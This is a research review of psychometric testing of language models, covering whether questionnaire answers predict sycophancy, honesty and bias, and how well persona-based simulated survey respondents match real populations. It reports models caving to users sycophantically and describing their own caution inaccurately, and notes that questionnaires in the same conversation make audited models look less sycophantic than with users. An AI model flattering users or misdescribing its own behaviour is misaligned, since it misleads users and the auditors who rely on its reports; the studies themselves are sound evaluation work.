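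When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers had an average correlation of .40 with behaviour across the honesty, sycophancy and card tasks. This figure combines intention with the part of the theory the researchers considered most relevant to each task, such as attitude for honesty. It is within the range found in people. The best Big Five correlations on these tasks were .06 to .07. Across all four tasks, 3 of 88 Big Five correlations were significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction.

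The contrast is weaker evidence against the Big Five than it looks. Asking about two opposing policies creates large differences between a model's answers, but the Big Five items were the same every time, so a model's scores could vary only with the system prompt, the temperature and the random seed. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire under the same settings, the two sets of scores correlated at only .01 to .10, depending on the trait. The differences between runs were therefore mostly noise, which can't predict behaviour. Han and colleagues used the same kind of variation, so their negative result within each model has the same weakness.

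Kocielnik and colleagues reply that the Big Five scales had good internal consistency, at least when the models played personas. But a model's answers to the items on a scale can be consistent within one run even if its score changes in the next.

The .40 correlation also needs careful interpretation. On the honesty and sycophancy tasks, most of the correlation comes from the difference between the two policies. The observations form one cluster for each policy, and within a cluster there is little relation between answers and behaviour. For sycophancy, the researchers compared each model's answers and behaviour under the two policies with all settings held constant. A bigger change in intention did not go with a bigger change in how often the model switched (r = −.02), but in the card game it did (r = .46).

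### Separate conversations

A model doing real work will rarely have its questionnaire answers in its context window, so Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questions and the task in separate conversations. The last column below shows how closely the models' behaviour in separate conversations matched their behaviour in a single conversation.

| Task | Questions about | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Match in behaviour |
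|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | Intention | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Social bias | Intention | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The link disappeared for sycophancy but mostly remained for honesty. In the card game, the link was weak to begin with, and the drop was not significant.

Models answered the sycophancy questions fairly consistently between the two arrangements, with a correlation of .59, so the change was mainly in their behaviour. They gave in to the user about 0 per cent of the time after questions about independent judgement, 43 per cent after questions about deferring, and 55 per cent with no questionnaire in the conversation.

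The questions primed the model, affecting what it did next even though nothing in the prompt told it to follow the policy they described. The same happened in the card game, where models turned over an average of 8.9 cards without a questionnaire, 8.1 after questions about avoiding losses, and 18.9 after questions about seeking gains.

Even the Big Five questionnaire (BFI), which had nothing to do with the tasks, changed behaviour. With it in the conversation, models gave in to the user 17 per cent of the time instead of 55, and turned over 13.2 cards instead of 8.9. An auditor who gives a model a personality test and then checks it for sycophancy in the same conversation could therefore conclude that the model is much less sycophantic than it will be with its users.

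The surviving honesty result depends on a few models. In separate conversations, the correlation was at least .86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, but no higher than .15 for seven of the other eight. The two honesty policies also aren't opposites, because a model could keep its confidence both in line with accuracy and stable. Kocielnik and colleagues treat this result as provisional.

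With all the tasks pooled, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, the one clear success in the earlier study, fell from .72 to −.14.

### Does promising to be fair make a model more biased?

The negative correlations for social bias suggest that models whose answers express stronger intentions to avoid stereotypes produce more stereotypes. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose efforts to suppress a bias backfire, and suggest that safety training has changed models' statements about bias more than it has changed the associations they learned.

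The scoring offers a simpler explanation for the negative correlation. Suppose a model rates its intention to sort words without bias at 7 and its intention to sort them by intuition at 3, then gives the same stereotyped answers both times. Those answers fit the first intention poorly and the second well, so the higher rating goes with the poorer fit. The correlation is therefore negative even though the model's behaviour never changed.

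The other results support this reading. Behaviour on the bias task was almost identical in the two arrangements, with a correlation of .98, and changed little between policies. Changes in intention had a weak positive correlation, .16, with changes in the raw bias score, so there is little evidence that good intentions make a model more biased. But a model can still strongly endorse sorting words without bias and go on producing stereotypes.

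### Personas don't restore the link

Kocielnik and colleagues also ran a version in which they varied the persona instead of the settings, using 30 personas such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a youth pastor who plays video games. The personas made self-reports more repeatable. The correlation between openness scores from two separate conversations rose from .01 to .61, so noise was less of a problem for this trait than in the earlier comparison.

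The scores still didn't predict behaviour in separate conversations. For the questions about planned behaviour, the correlation for sycophancy rose only from −.07 to .09, and honesty's fell from .53 to .38. No model that had failed with varied settings succeeded with personas. The Big Five correlations stayed near zero. But most of these personas are defined by a job or hobby, which gives the model little reason to be more or less agreeable. Personas with sharper contrasts in personality might have had a larger effect.

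### Questions about a chatbot's own habits

Developers choosing between models want to know whether differences in scores predict differences in behavior. Among the eleven models that Kocielnik and colleagues tested, those that scored higher on neuroticism tended to take less risk, as expected, but those that scored higher on openness tended to show more social bias, the opposite of the pattern in people. Eleven models are too few to answer the question well.

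*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* makes a larger comparison, using the questionnaire that Contreras wrote for language models. Questions about human life therefore can't explain a gap between answers and behaviour. He started from 12 habits that researchers had already seen vary between models, including flattery, hedging and apologising.

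The questionnaire's direct statements describe things an observer could see, using phrases such as "I tend to" instead of "I feel". They don't use "always" or "never", because those words draw the same answer from every model. They also avoid self-criticism. A model will rarely agree that it refuses requests unnecessarily, so the statement is worded "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable".

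To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests, four for each of the five factors he had found in the models' answers. One asks for restaurant recommendations, which a bold model can answer with firm opinions but does not have to. Each model answered every request five times, giving 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these. Three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each rated all the responses except those from their own developer's models.

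The table shows how the three sources correlated across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and AI judges agreed moderately well about how the models behave, but the models' descriptions of themselves were almost unrelated to the human ratings. The correlation averaged .09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Among people, John and colleagues found correlations of .47 to .67 between self-reports and peers' ratings of them.

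Noisy human ratings can't explain the gap. Guardedness, which covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests, had the most reliable human ratings of the five. Ratings that reliable could have correlated with self-reports at up to about .78, but the correlation was −.14. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about two standard deviations below the average model on self-reported guardedness, while people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reported score was also a little below average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

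The result also can't be explained by the difficulty of predicting single acts from broad traits. A trait should predict an average over many occasions better than it predicts one act, and each model's human score was an average of several responses, usually with more than 30 ratings.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation is .40, which is 71 per cent of what perfect agreement would have produced given the unreliable measurements. But the interval runs from −.18 to .70, and confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models. Models that called themselves verbose didn't write noticeably more words (r = .12), but they were somewhat more likely to add offers of further help (r = .35).

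Models' self-reports of responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, agreed much better with AI judges' ratings than with people's, although both rated the same models. The agreement with AI judges remained after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks. The difference between AI judges and people was significant in a single test (p = .04) and needs to be replicated. If it replicates, a developer who validated the questionnaire only against AI judges would find strong support for a score that agrees only weakly with people's ratings.

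Contreras's study used only twenty requests, which cover a small part of what chatbots do, and its intervals for individual factors are wide. The interval for guardedness runs from −.49 to .16, so a weak positive relation is still possible. The models also answered the questionnaire with numbers and the requests with ordinary text, which may partly explain the mismatch between the two. But the same difference in format exists when an auditor uses a questionnaire to predict how a model will chat.

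### What a developer or auditor can claim

A questionnaire score shows how a model describes itself under particular prompts, for example as cautious. Scores can help show whether an update has changed how a model presents itself, or whether a persona prompt has had some effect. An odd score can also suggest what to test next. But a model's description of itself as cautious isn't enough to conclude that it will act cautiously, and a low score on a flattering trait isn't evidence of bad behaviour either.

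Claims about a model's sycophancy, honesty or bias should be based on tests of those behaviours in conversations without a questionnaire. If a product gives its model a persona, the tests should include it, because a persona that changes how the model describes itself may not change what it does.

Questions about specific intentions might eventually replace some behavioural testing. For instance, Claude Haiku 4.5's attitude to calibrated confidence correlated closely with how it handled confidence in a separate conversation. But finding this link required measuring the model's behaviour. The questions would save work only if the link also held for new tasks or later versions of the model, which neither study tested.

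## How are simulated respondents made, and do their average answers match people's?

Researchers mostly use simulated respondents to estimate averages, such as the mean extraversion of nurses or the share of Koreans who use AI chatbots. They can check these estimates when real people have already answered the same question.

### Making one respondent

The researcher first chooses a person, who may be a real participant in an earlier survey or an invented character. The next step is to write the persona, add a questionnaire item and tell the model how to reply. An invented example:

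> You are Rosa, a 47-year-old bus driver who lives in Leeds with two teenage sons. You left school at 16 and go to church most Sundays. Answer as Rosa would. How far do you agree with the statement "I am outgoing, sociable"? Reply with one number, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

If the model replies 4, that answer must come from what it associates with bus drivers, mothers or churchgoers, and from any tendency to choose certain numbers, because the persona doesn't specify whether Rosa is outgoing. The researcher can use the written answer or ask the model how likely someone like Rosa is to choose each option.

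Researchers then give the same item to hundreds or thousands of personas, sometimes several times each. This repetition averages out random variation in the answers but doesn't remove bias. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) used EXAONE, a Korean model made by LG, to answer a survey as about 8,000 personas. When they put the same questions to a sample of these personas five times, randomness accounted for about two thirds of the variance in the answers. Yet three complete runs of the panel each differed from the real survey by 13.7 to 13.8 percentage points on average, and averaging each persona's three answers didn't reduce the error. Running a panel of this size costs about $25 with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

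The last step is weighting, which makes the mix of personas match the population:

estimate = sum over groups of (population share × average answer in the group)

Suppose half the personas are under 50, compared with 60 per cent of the population. If 70 per cent of the younger personas and 40 per cent of the older ones say yes, the raw average is 55 per cent and the weighted average is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40, or 58 per cent. Weighting corrects the age mix but not the personas' answers, so if 80 per cent of real people aged 50 or over would have said yes, the estimate is still far too low.

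### What goes into the persona

The simplest personas are lists of demographic facts. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave models a person's age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party as bullet points. Rewriting the list as a sentence changed about 9 per cent of the answers from two Claude models, while running the same prompt twice changed only 1 to 3 per cent. Some of a simulated respondent's answers therefore depend on how the researcher words the persona.

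A life story gives the model more information about the person it simulates. Kim and Cho took theirs from Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a public collection of about a million fictional Koreans whose ages, jobs and regions follow official statistics and whose life stories were written by a language model. When the prompt gave only age and sex, the average error was 18.3 points for Gemini and 21.3 for EXAONE. With the full persona, it fell to 17.0 for Gemini and 13.8 for EXAONE.

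Invented details can also make simulated answers match people's less well. Kim and Cho mention a benchmark on the Seoul Survey in which adding life stories gave a worse fit than demographics alone. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) describes earlier work in which simulated populations matched real election and survey results less closely as models made up more attributes for each persona. If the model that writes these details represents the population in a skewed way, each added hobby or opinion can carry that skew into the answers.

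Other personas start from what real people have written or said. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025), a model condenses a person's long posts into a short narrative. Interviews provide more information and cover subjects the researcher chose. According to Kim and Cho, earlier work found that agents built from interviews simulated people's survey answers better than agents given only demographics.

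Researchers can put a person's earlier survey answers into the prompt word for word. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) uses a panel of 2,058 people who completed questionnaires on personality, values and thinking style. The prompt lists all of a person's answers to one questionnaire, and the model then fills in a different one in a new conversation. Using the answers instead of a summary keeps anyone's idea of what an "agreeable" person is like out of the prompt.

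Richer personas need real data about each individual. Simulating 1,000 people from interviews takes 1,000 interviews, so researchers still have to pay to recruit everyone, though they can save money on asking them more questions later. Demographic personas avoid the recruiting cost but give the model much less information.

To test the method itself, researchers sometimes start from known personality scores and write descriptions to match. Okada and colleagues randomly drew their personas' scores from a distribution in which the five traits correlate as they do in people.

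### The original case for silicon samples

Lisa Argyle, Ethan Busby and colleagues introduced silicon samples in *Out of One, Many* (2022), which *Political Analysis* published in 2023. They wrote thousands of backstories from the details of real participants in American surveys, mainly the 2012, 2016 and 2020 waves of the American National Election Studies (ANES), and used GPT-3, a model from 2020, to create one "silicon subject" for each participant.

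Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 had absorbed many different leanings, each tied to a demographic group, rather than the one uniform bias that researchers often described at the time. They expected a matching backstory to bring out a given group's leaning. They called this property algorithmic fidelity and tested it on the words people use to describe partisans, on votes, and on answers to closed-ended questions.

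*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes the last of these tests, which used twelve facts about each of about 2,400 people from the 2016 ANES. The prompt gave GPT-3 all but one of the facts about a person, and the model had to supply the missing one. The simulated answers matched the real distributions of opinion and the correlations between attitudes reasonably well.

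This was a striking result for a model that nobody had trained to imitate survey respondents, but the setting was favourable. The prompts could include how a person had voted, which strongly predicts the person's other political views, and American voters are among the most written-about people in the world. The study established that a model can match averages for one well-documented population on one kind of question. Separate evidence is needed to show whether it can do so for personality, or for people in other countries.

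### What default models can't tell us

Salecha and colleagues found that models shift their Big Five answers toward what people admire. *The Personality Trap* (2026), a study of personas written by language models, cites this finding as an important concern about profiling with questionnaires. The finding is also commonly used to argue against simulated respondents, but it may not mean that simulated people will look too good as well.

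That conclusion doesn't follow from the experiment, because all eight of its models answered without a persona. If the prompt describes an anxious man who forgets appointments, a capable model has good reason to agree with "Worry about things", whatever it would answer by default. With a persona, the bias may vanish, weaken, or appear only for traits the persona doesn't cover. Rosa's persona, for example, includes nothing about being outgoing.

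A direct test would use personas built from real people whose scores are known. The researcher would check whether the simulated average is more flattering than the real one, and whether the gap grows when the prompt contains more items.

### Invented people with real-looking averages

de Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024), in *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*, ran an early large test with personas. They had GPT-4 invent 2,000 people, each with an age, a gender, an occupation and three short phrases. One was a 32-year-old software engineer who loves puzzles and is "always eager to learn something new". A later version of GPT-4 then completed the BFI-10, a ten-item Big Five questionnaire, ten times for each persona, with the items in a new random order each time.

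The personas' average answers to the ten items correlated at .93 with averages from a published study of people. This means the items had a similar order and relative spacing, but the averages themselves differed considerably. GPT-4's were closer to the ends of the scale. Its personas averaged 4.89 out of 5 on "does a thorough job" and 1.17 on "tends to be lazy".

The .93 correlation is also easier to reach than it looks. The five flattering items, such as being outgoing or relaxed, each averaged at least 3.5 among the personas, and the five less flattering ones each averaged at most 2.51. People tend to rate themselves the same way. Answers that rated good qualities above bad ones would probably correlate well with human averages too, even if the respondent knew nothing about any population.

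GPT-4's extreme scores may come from the personas it invented, although the scores resemble the desirability bias found in default models. If a model invents people who are keen to learn and devoted to their work, they are already conscientious before the questionnaire begins. The prompt also told GPT-4 to rate the person or complete the questionnaire for them, which is closer to an observer's rating than to a self-report. When de Winter and colleagues asked for "cinematic" personas instead, the new set was more malevolent on average, so the average of an invented sample depends heavily on which personas the model invents.

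### Real people, simulated from their posts

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, avoided that problem by simulating real people. They took 125 Facebook users from the MyPersonality dataset, which contains users' posts and Big Five scores. Each user had written at least 25 posts, totalling 867 words on average. They prompted each model to adopt the perspective of the posts' author and answer the 60 items of the BFI-2, either one at a time or all at once. The models were GPT-4 and three small open models, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

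The researchers measured the average distance between a user's real and simulated trait scores, in points on the 1-to-5 scale. They did the same for two alternatives that use no information about the user. In one, the same model answered with no posts in the prompt. In the other, they drew a score at random from the distribution in a large internet sample. The table gives some of the results.

| Trait and format | Model | With posts | Without posts | Random draw |
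|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, one item at a time | GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Openness, one item at a time | Gemma 7B | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Agreeableness, one item at a time | GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Agreeableness, all items at once | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Neuroticism, all items at once | Gemma 7B | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.97 |

When the posts are included, the error in every row is lower than the random draw's, but in two rows it is slightly lower still without them. A low error therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything about the person.

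A random draw is also a weak baseline. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, two independent draws differ by 2σ/√π on average, or about 1.13σ. Always guessing the mean gives an average error of σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, which is 29 per cent lower and requires no information about any individual. If the users' scores followed the same distribution as the internet sample, guessing the mean would reduce the error for openness from 0.68 to about 0.48, slightly below the 0.50 that GPT-4 reached after reading each user's posts.

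GPT-4's errors on openness also varied widely, from about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of users to 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The users' median openness was 4.25, so a model that makes nearly everyone sound open will do well on average despite doing badly for users who aren't open.

A large error in a model's default answers can shrink a good deal once the model has a person to imitate. Without posts, Llama's agreeableness score was off by 1.33 points on average when it saw all 60 items together, and adding the posts roughly halved that error. Di Cursi and colleagues report the size of the errors but not their direction, so their figures don't show whether the remaining errors were flattering.

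Giving the models longer stretches of a user's posts didn't reliably reduce the error, which sometimes fell, sometimes rose and often fluctuated. When the researchers replaced the posts with the user's actual Big Five scores, GPT-4 reproduced extraversion and neuroticism well, including for users with unusually high or low scores. The smaller models did so much less consistently. Some of the difficulty is therefore in turning a known personality into answers, not only in inferring it from posts.

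Simulating fictional characters is an easier test. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B answered Big Five items as characters such as Tony Soprano, and its scores fell within the range of 300,000 real respondents. That range includes almost any score, so this is weak evidence of accuracy.

### Attitudes in the United States and 63 countries

Public surveys allow larger comparisons than personality questionnaires, because thousands of people have answered the same questions. Chen and colleagues used ten questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans, and 16 from the World Values Survey (WVS), covering 63 countries. The GSS topics include happiness, abortion, the death penalty and confidence in banks. The WVS topics include corruption, immigration, science and the importance of God. The human data came from 14,704 Americans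 and 91,774 WVS respondents.

For each question, the researchers used four models to simulate about 100 of these people from their demographics. They did this with two prompts, one asking for a single answer and the other for the probability of each option. They compared the overall shares of simulated and real answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no option in common.

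| Model | GSS, one answer | GSS, probabilities | WVS, one answer | WVS, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .090 | .011 | .382 | .046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .082 | .017 | .274 | .037 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .056 | .023 | .232 | .130 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .072 | .016 | .293 | .046 |

Asking for probabilities brought every model's answers much closer to people's. This is probably because a model that always gives the likelier answer will report 100 per cent in favour of a policy that 60 per cent of people with a certain profile favour, while a model asked for probabilities can reply "60 and 40". But the smaller models often gave unusable replies in this format. Llama 3.1 8B did so 85 per cent of the time on the WVS and 57 per cent on the GSS, and Haiku did so 40 per cent of the time on the WVS.

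Chen and colleagues describe the GSS figures of .011 to .023 as essentially the human distribution, which is generous by the standards of opinion polling. On a yes/no question that splits people evenly, a divergence of .011 means the model is off by about 12 percentage points, and .023 means about 18.

The researchers also checked whether the models could predict individuals' answers. They mainly compared the models with a lookup table, which finds people with the same demographics in the other half of the survey data and returns their most common answer. On the GSS, the table was right 58.9 per cent of the time. The best model, Sonnet, tied with it, and an ordinary logistic regression on the same demographics reached 62.2 per cent. On the WVS, the table was right about 39 per cent of the time, while the models were right 17 to 28 per cent of the time.

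The WVS gap looks smaller when near misses get partial credit. Most of those questions have ten-point scales, where answering 7 instead of 8 otherwise counts as completely wrong. Measured by distance, the models' single answers were slightly worse than the lookup table's, missing by at least 1.83 points on average compared with 1.74.

A lookup table has an advantage because it uses answers from thousands of people to the same question, which a researcher with a new question wouldn't have. Still, in this comparison, these models, given a person's demographics, added nothing to what a simple count of similar people's answers would have revealed. They also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, which an overall average can hide.

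### Media habits in Korea

Kim and Cho compared their two panels, of about 8,000 personas each, with the 2024 Korea Media Panel Survey, in which interviewers visited households and questioned 8,693 people. They used eight yes/no questions about digital services, a more concrete subject than attitudes. The average error across these questions was 17.0 points for Gemini and 13.8 for EXAONE, while sampling error in the real survey was below 1 point for each question.

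The next table shows Gemini's results for a smaller set of 1,141 personas, who answered the questions first in a fixed order and then in random orders. The figures are percentages of users, and those for YouTube and short videos cover only people who use streaming services.

| Service | People | Gemini, fixed order | Gemini, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 93.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mobile messenger | 92.5 | 98.2 | 97.5 |
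| Streaming video | 89.2 | 64.1 | 62.7 |
| Short videos | 69.8 | 33.4 | 60.1 |
| Social networks | 61.4 | 49.5 | 53.2 |
| Paid content subscription | 22.9 | 40.1 | 49.8 |
| Generative AI | 13.8 | 41.1 | 46.9 |
| Metaverse | 5.5 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

In the fixed order, Gemini came within 7 points of the real figures for YouTube, messengers and the metaverse. But it missed by 25 points on streaming video, which nearly everyone uses, and by even more on generative AI and short videos. In the full panels, the eight averages correlated with the real ones at .81 for Gemini and .91 for EXAONE, so both models roughly reproduced which services are more popular than others. But the estimates were too inaccurate to show whether 14 or 41 per cent of Koreans use generative AI.

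Timing probably explains some of that error. The share of survey respondents using generative AI rose from 13.7 per cent in 2024 to 31.6 per cent in 2025. Compared with the 2025 figure, the same simulated answers were too high by only 7 points for Gemini and 5 for EXAONE. The simulated answers may have reflected a later year than 2024, although Kim and Cho couldn't tell whether this came from the models' training, the recently written life stories, or a general tendency to portray new technology as spreading fast.

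The error on short videos had more to do with the question's wording. The survey calls them a "short-form OTT service", and in Korea "OTT" suggests paid streaming such as Netflix. When the researchers replaced the term with the names YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok, the share of personas who said yes rose from 31.6 to 76.8 per cent for Gemini and from 52.9 to 81.3 per cent for EXAONE. Nobody ran the same experiment on people, who might also be sensitive to the wording. Still, Gemini's 45-point change is larger than most differences that surveys are used to measure.

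Before any statistical correction, the panels were less accurate than simple alternatives. Kim and Cho divided the population into 14 groups by sex and age and estimated each group's average. Gemini's estimates were off by 18.3 points and EXAONE's by 15.1, while using the real survey's national average for every group gave an error of 11.6. For the six items also included in the previous year's survey, in 2023, each group's 2023 average was off by only 3.7 points, compared with more than 13 for either model.

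### Which way do the errors run?

*Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025) reports that models show a strong bias on each topic and little variation in their answers, but the direction of the bias changes randomly from one topic to the next. Researchers therefore can't correct the answers by subtracting a constant error, as they could if simulated people were always ten points too liberal.

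The study therefore contradicts critics who expect models to consistently reflect the views of particular social groups, but it reaches the same conclusion that models can't yet replace people in opinion research. In practice, checking a simulation on questions about immigration shows little about how it will err on questions about religion.

Errors in random directions can also make a bad simulation look good. In the Korean study, the average "yes" rate across all eight services was 55.9 per cent for people, 52.5 for Gemini and 59.5 for EXAONE. Each model's overestimates and underestimates mostly cancelled out, so its average was within 4 points of people's, although its typical error on a single service was about four times as large.

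Some errors follow a pattern within one subject. *AI as Respondent*, a conference paper on how people judge families, reports that models put too much weight on harmony and respect, as though they were describing an ideal family. This resembles social desirability bias. It doesn't contradict the finding that errors go in random directions, because that finding concerns differences between topics.

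Models also differ in response style. On 5-point questions about attitudes to technology, real respondents in Korea averaged 2.83, Gemini's personas 2.54 and EXAONE's 3.03. EXAONE's higher scores could reflect a habit of agreeing, but the questionnaire had no reverse-keyed items, so Kim and Cho couldn't separate agreement from real enthusiasm. A researcher who had used only one of the models might have concluded that simulated people are too cautious about technology or too keen on it, depending on which one they used.

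### Familiar topics and well-documented countries

Kim and Cho suggest that their results were much worse than those of Argyle and colleagues because the use of new technology in Korea changes fast and appears less in the models' training text than American political opinions, which change slowly. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different models, personas and questions, so comparing them can't isolate the reason.

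ChatGPT also simulated public opinion better for Western, English-speaking nations than for others, according to an earlier study described in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026). *Measuring the Machine* (2026) summarises research in which models' default answers reflected Western European values. Prompting the models to answer as someone from a given culture brought them closer to people's real answers in more than 70 per cent of countries.

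Every model in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues did worse on the WVS, an international survey, than on the GSS. This is uncertain support for the same view, because the questions differ as much as the populations do. Every GSS question has between two and four options, while 11 of the 16 WVS questions have ten-point scales. Even the lookup table, whose only information about culture comes from respondents' answers, dropped from 59 per cent on the GSS to 39 per cent on the WVS. A fair test would ask simulated people in each country the same questions, on the same scales.

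Results on the WVS also vary between studies. *Llms, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025) found that a random forest, a standard prediction method trained on real answers, was only slightly more accurate than language models given none. The paper presents this as a strength of language models, because they can also attempt questions that nobody has asked before. However, a model's accuracy on a new question has to be judged from its accuracy on similar ones, and the direction of its errors changes from topic to topic.

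## Do simulated people vary and hang together as real people do?

If half the people in a town answer 1 to "I am outgoing" and half answer 5, a simulated town where everyone answers 3 has the right average, but nobody in it answers as a real resident does. Researchers usually also want to know how much people differ, whether managers differ from other staff, whether people who enjoy their work also do it well, or what one particular person would say. A simulation can get all of this wrong even when its averages are right.

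### Too little spread

In an early study, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate their warmth towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those of real Americans in the ANES surveys of 2016 to 2020. But the simulated ratings varied less than the human ones and shifted with the wording of the prompt. Regressions on them also gave different coefficients from regressions on the human data.

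Too little spread distorts even a simple comparison of two groups. Suppose managers score 0.2 points higher than other staff on a five-point extraversion scale, both among real people and in a simulation. Each group has 200 members, and the standard deviation within each group is 1.1 for real people and 0.5 for the simulation. The standard error of the difference measures how much the difference would typically vary from one sample to the next. It equals the standard deviation times √(2/200), which is one tenth of the standard deviation.

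| | Real people | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Difference in standard deviations | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Standard error | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Difference divided by standard error | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| p-value | .07 | < .001 |

The same 0.2-point difference looks more than twice as large in the simulation, and a doubtful result looks very firm. The error also affects how many people a researcher plans to recruit. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations requires about 475 people per group, while a difference of 0.40 requires only about 98. A researcher who relied on the simulation and recruited 98 real people per group would have only about a 25 per cent chance of a significant result.

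Adding more personas makes the problem worse. With 10,000 per group, the simulated standard error falls to 0.007 points, so even a difference of 0.02 points becomes statistically significant. The standard error formula assumes that each answer is a new draw from the population, but extra answers from a model only make the estimate of the model's own average more precise.

In this example the simulated spread is 45 per cent of the human spread, and some real simulations come close to that. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer 68 questions about work as 100 Lithuanian employees who had already answered them. In the median model, the spread was 55 per cent of the human spread on questions about work performance and 47 per cent on questions about engagement. The models chose the ends of the scale less often than people did and the midpoint more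 often.

In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt simulated 277 professional philosophers with seven models. Across 100 philosophical questions, the variance of the simulated answers was 1.8 to 3.6 times lower than that of the real philosophers' answers, so the standard deviation was 53 to 75 per cent of the human one.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey (ESS). On six of 15 attitude questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers had a larger variance than people's but still clustered on a few options. For example, a model that answered only 2 or 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 would produce a large variance but leave out everyone in between. On interest in politics, 80 per cent of Gemini's personas and 89 per cent of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested",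 compared with 33 per cent of people. A fifth of the people were not interested at all, an answer that almost no persona gave.

### Text about a group and text by it

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that the problem begins with the training data. People seldom mention their own group when they write. A blind woman who posts a cake recipe has no reason to mention that she is blind, so a model trained on the recipe can't connect it with blind people. The word "blind" appears mostly in text about blindness, much of it by sighted writers. A prompt that begins "You are a blind woman" may therefore produce what other people say about blind women instead of what blind women say.

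The researchers call this misportrayal. They distinguish it from flattening, in which a model gives much the same answer for every member of a group, although the real members disagree. In studies with 3,200 participants, four models and 16 demographic identities, they found evidence of both. They add that identity prompts can essentialise people by treating a group label as if it determined what someone thinks.

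Shi and Haupt found that language models can exaggerate how much philosophers' views differ by specialism. Specialists in ancient philosophy were only 1.9 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. The seven models predicted an average gap of 68.9 points, and the effect was significant in all of them. Philosophers of biology were 11.4 points more likely than their colleagues to hold that personal identity is biological, which also wasn't significant, but the models predicted a gap of 43 points.

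Models don't always exaggerate group differences. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one fact in each persona and had the models answer again. Changing a persona from ordinary employee to manager, or the reverse, moved its answers by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing education moved the answers by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44, though only 15 of the real employees had stopped at secondary school. Changing gender moved the answers by only 0.06, and the real employees showed no significant gender difference.

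Models varied a good deal around these averages, with shifts for managers ranging from 0.18 to 0.98. The size of the effect also depends on the unit, as in the invented example. When the researchers divided the manager shift by how much the shifts varied between personas, instead of by the human spread, the effect was 1.07. The better result may be because "manager" is only loosely related to how someone feels about work, whereas "ancient philosophy" points almost directly to Aristotle.

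Chuyao Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested how a country's name affects simulated survey answers. Two small open models answered 42 ESS questions as 685 people from each of 30 countries. When the persona gave only gender, age and birth year, the simulated country averages had no relation to the real ones (a median correlation of −.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to .52, and the name alone did equally well. Adding further political and economic details made the ranking of countries slightly less accurate.

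The models therefore seem to have one general expectation for each country, which changes little when they are given facts about the respondent. Wang can't tell whether this expectation comes from survey results in the training data or from national stereotypes. When the country's name was added, the simulated countries differed from one another only about a quarter as much as the real ones did. Averaging the real data from a country's neighbours, without a language model, ranked countries about as well as the models did and estimated their actual levels much more accurately.

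Some simulated country rankings were backwards because of the answer scale. On 11 questions, countries with higher real averages tended to have lower simulated ones. Ten of these questions used a scale on which lower numbers meant more of what was being measured, and the prompt gave only the range of numbers. When Wang described the endpoints in words for a set of 22 questions, the reversal largely disappeared.

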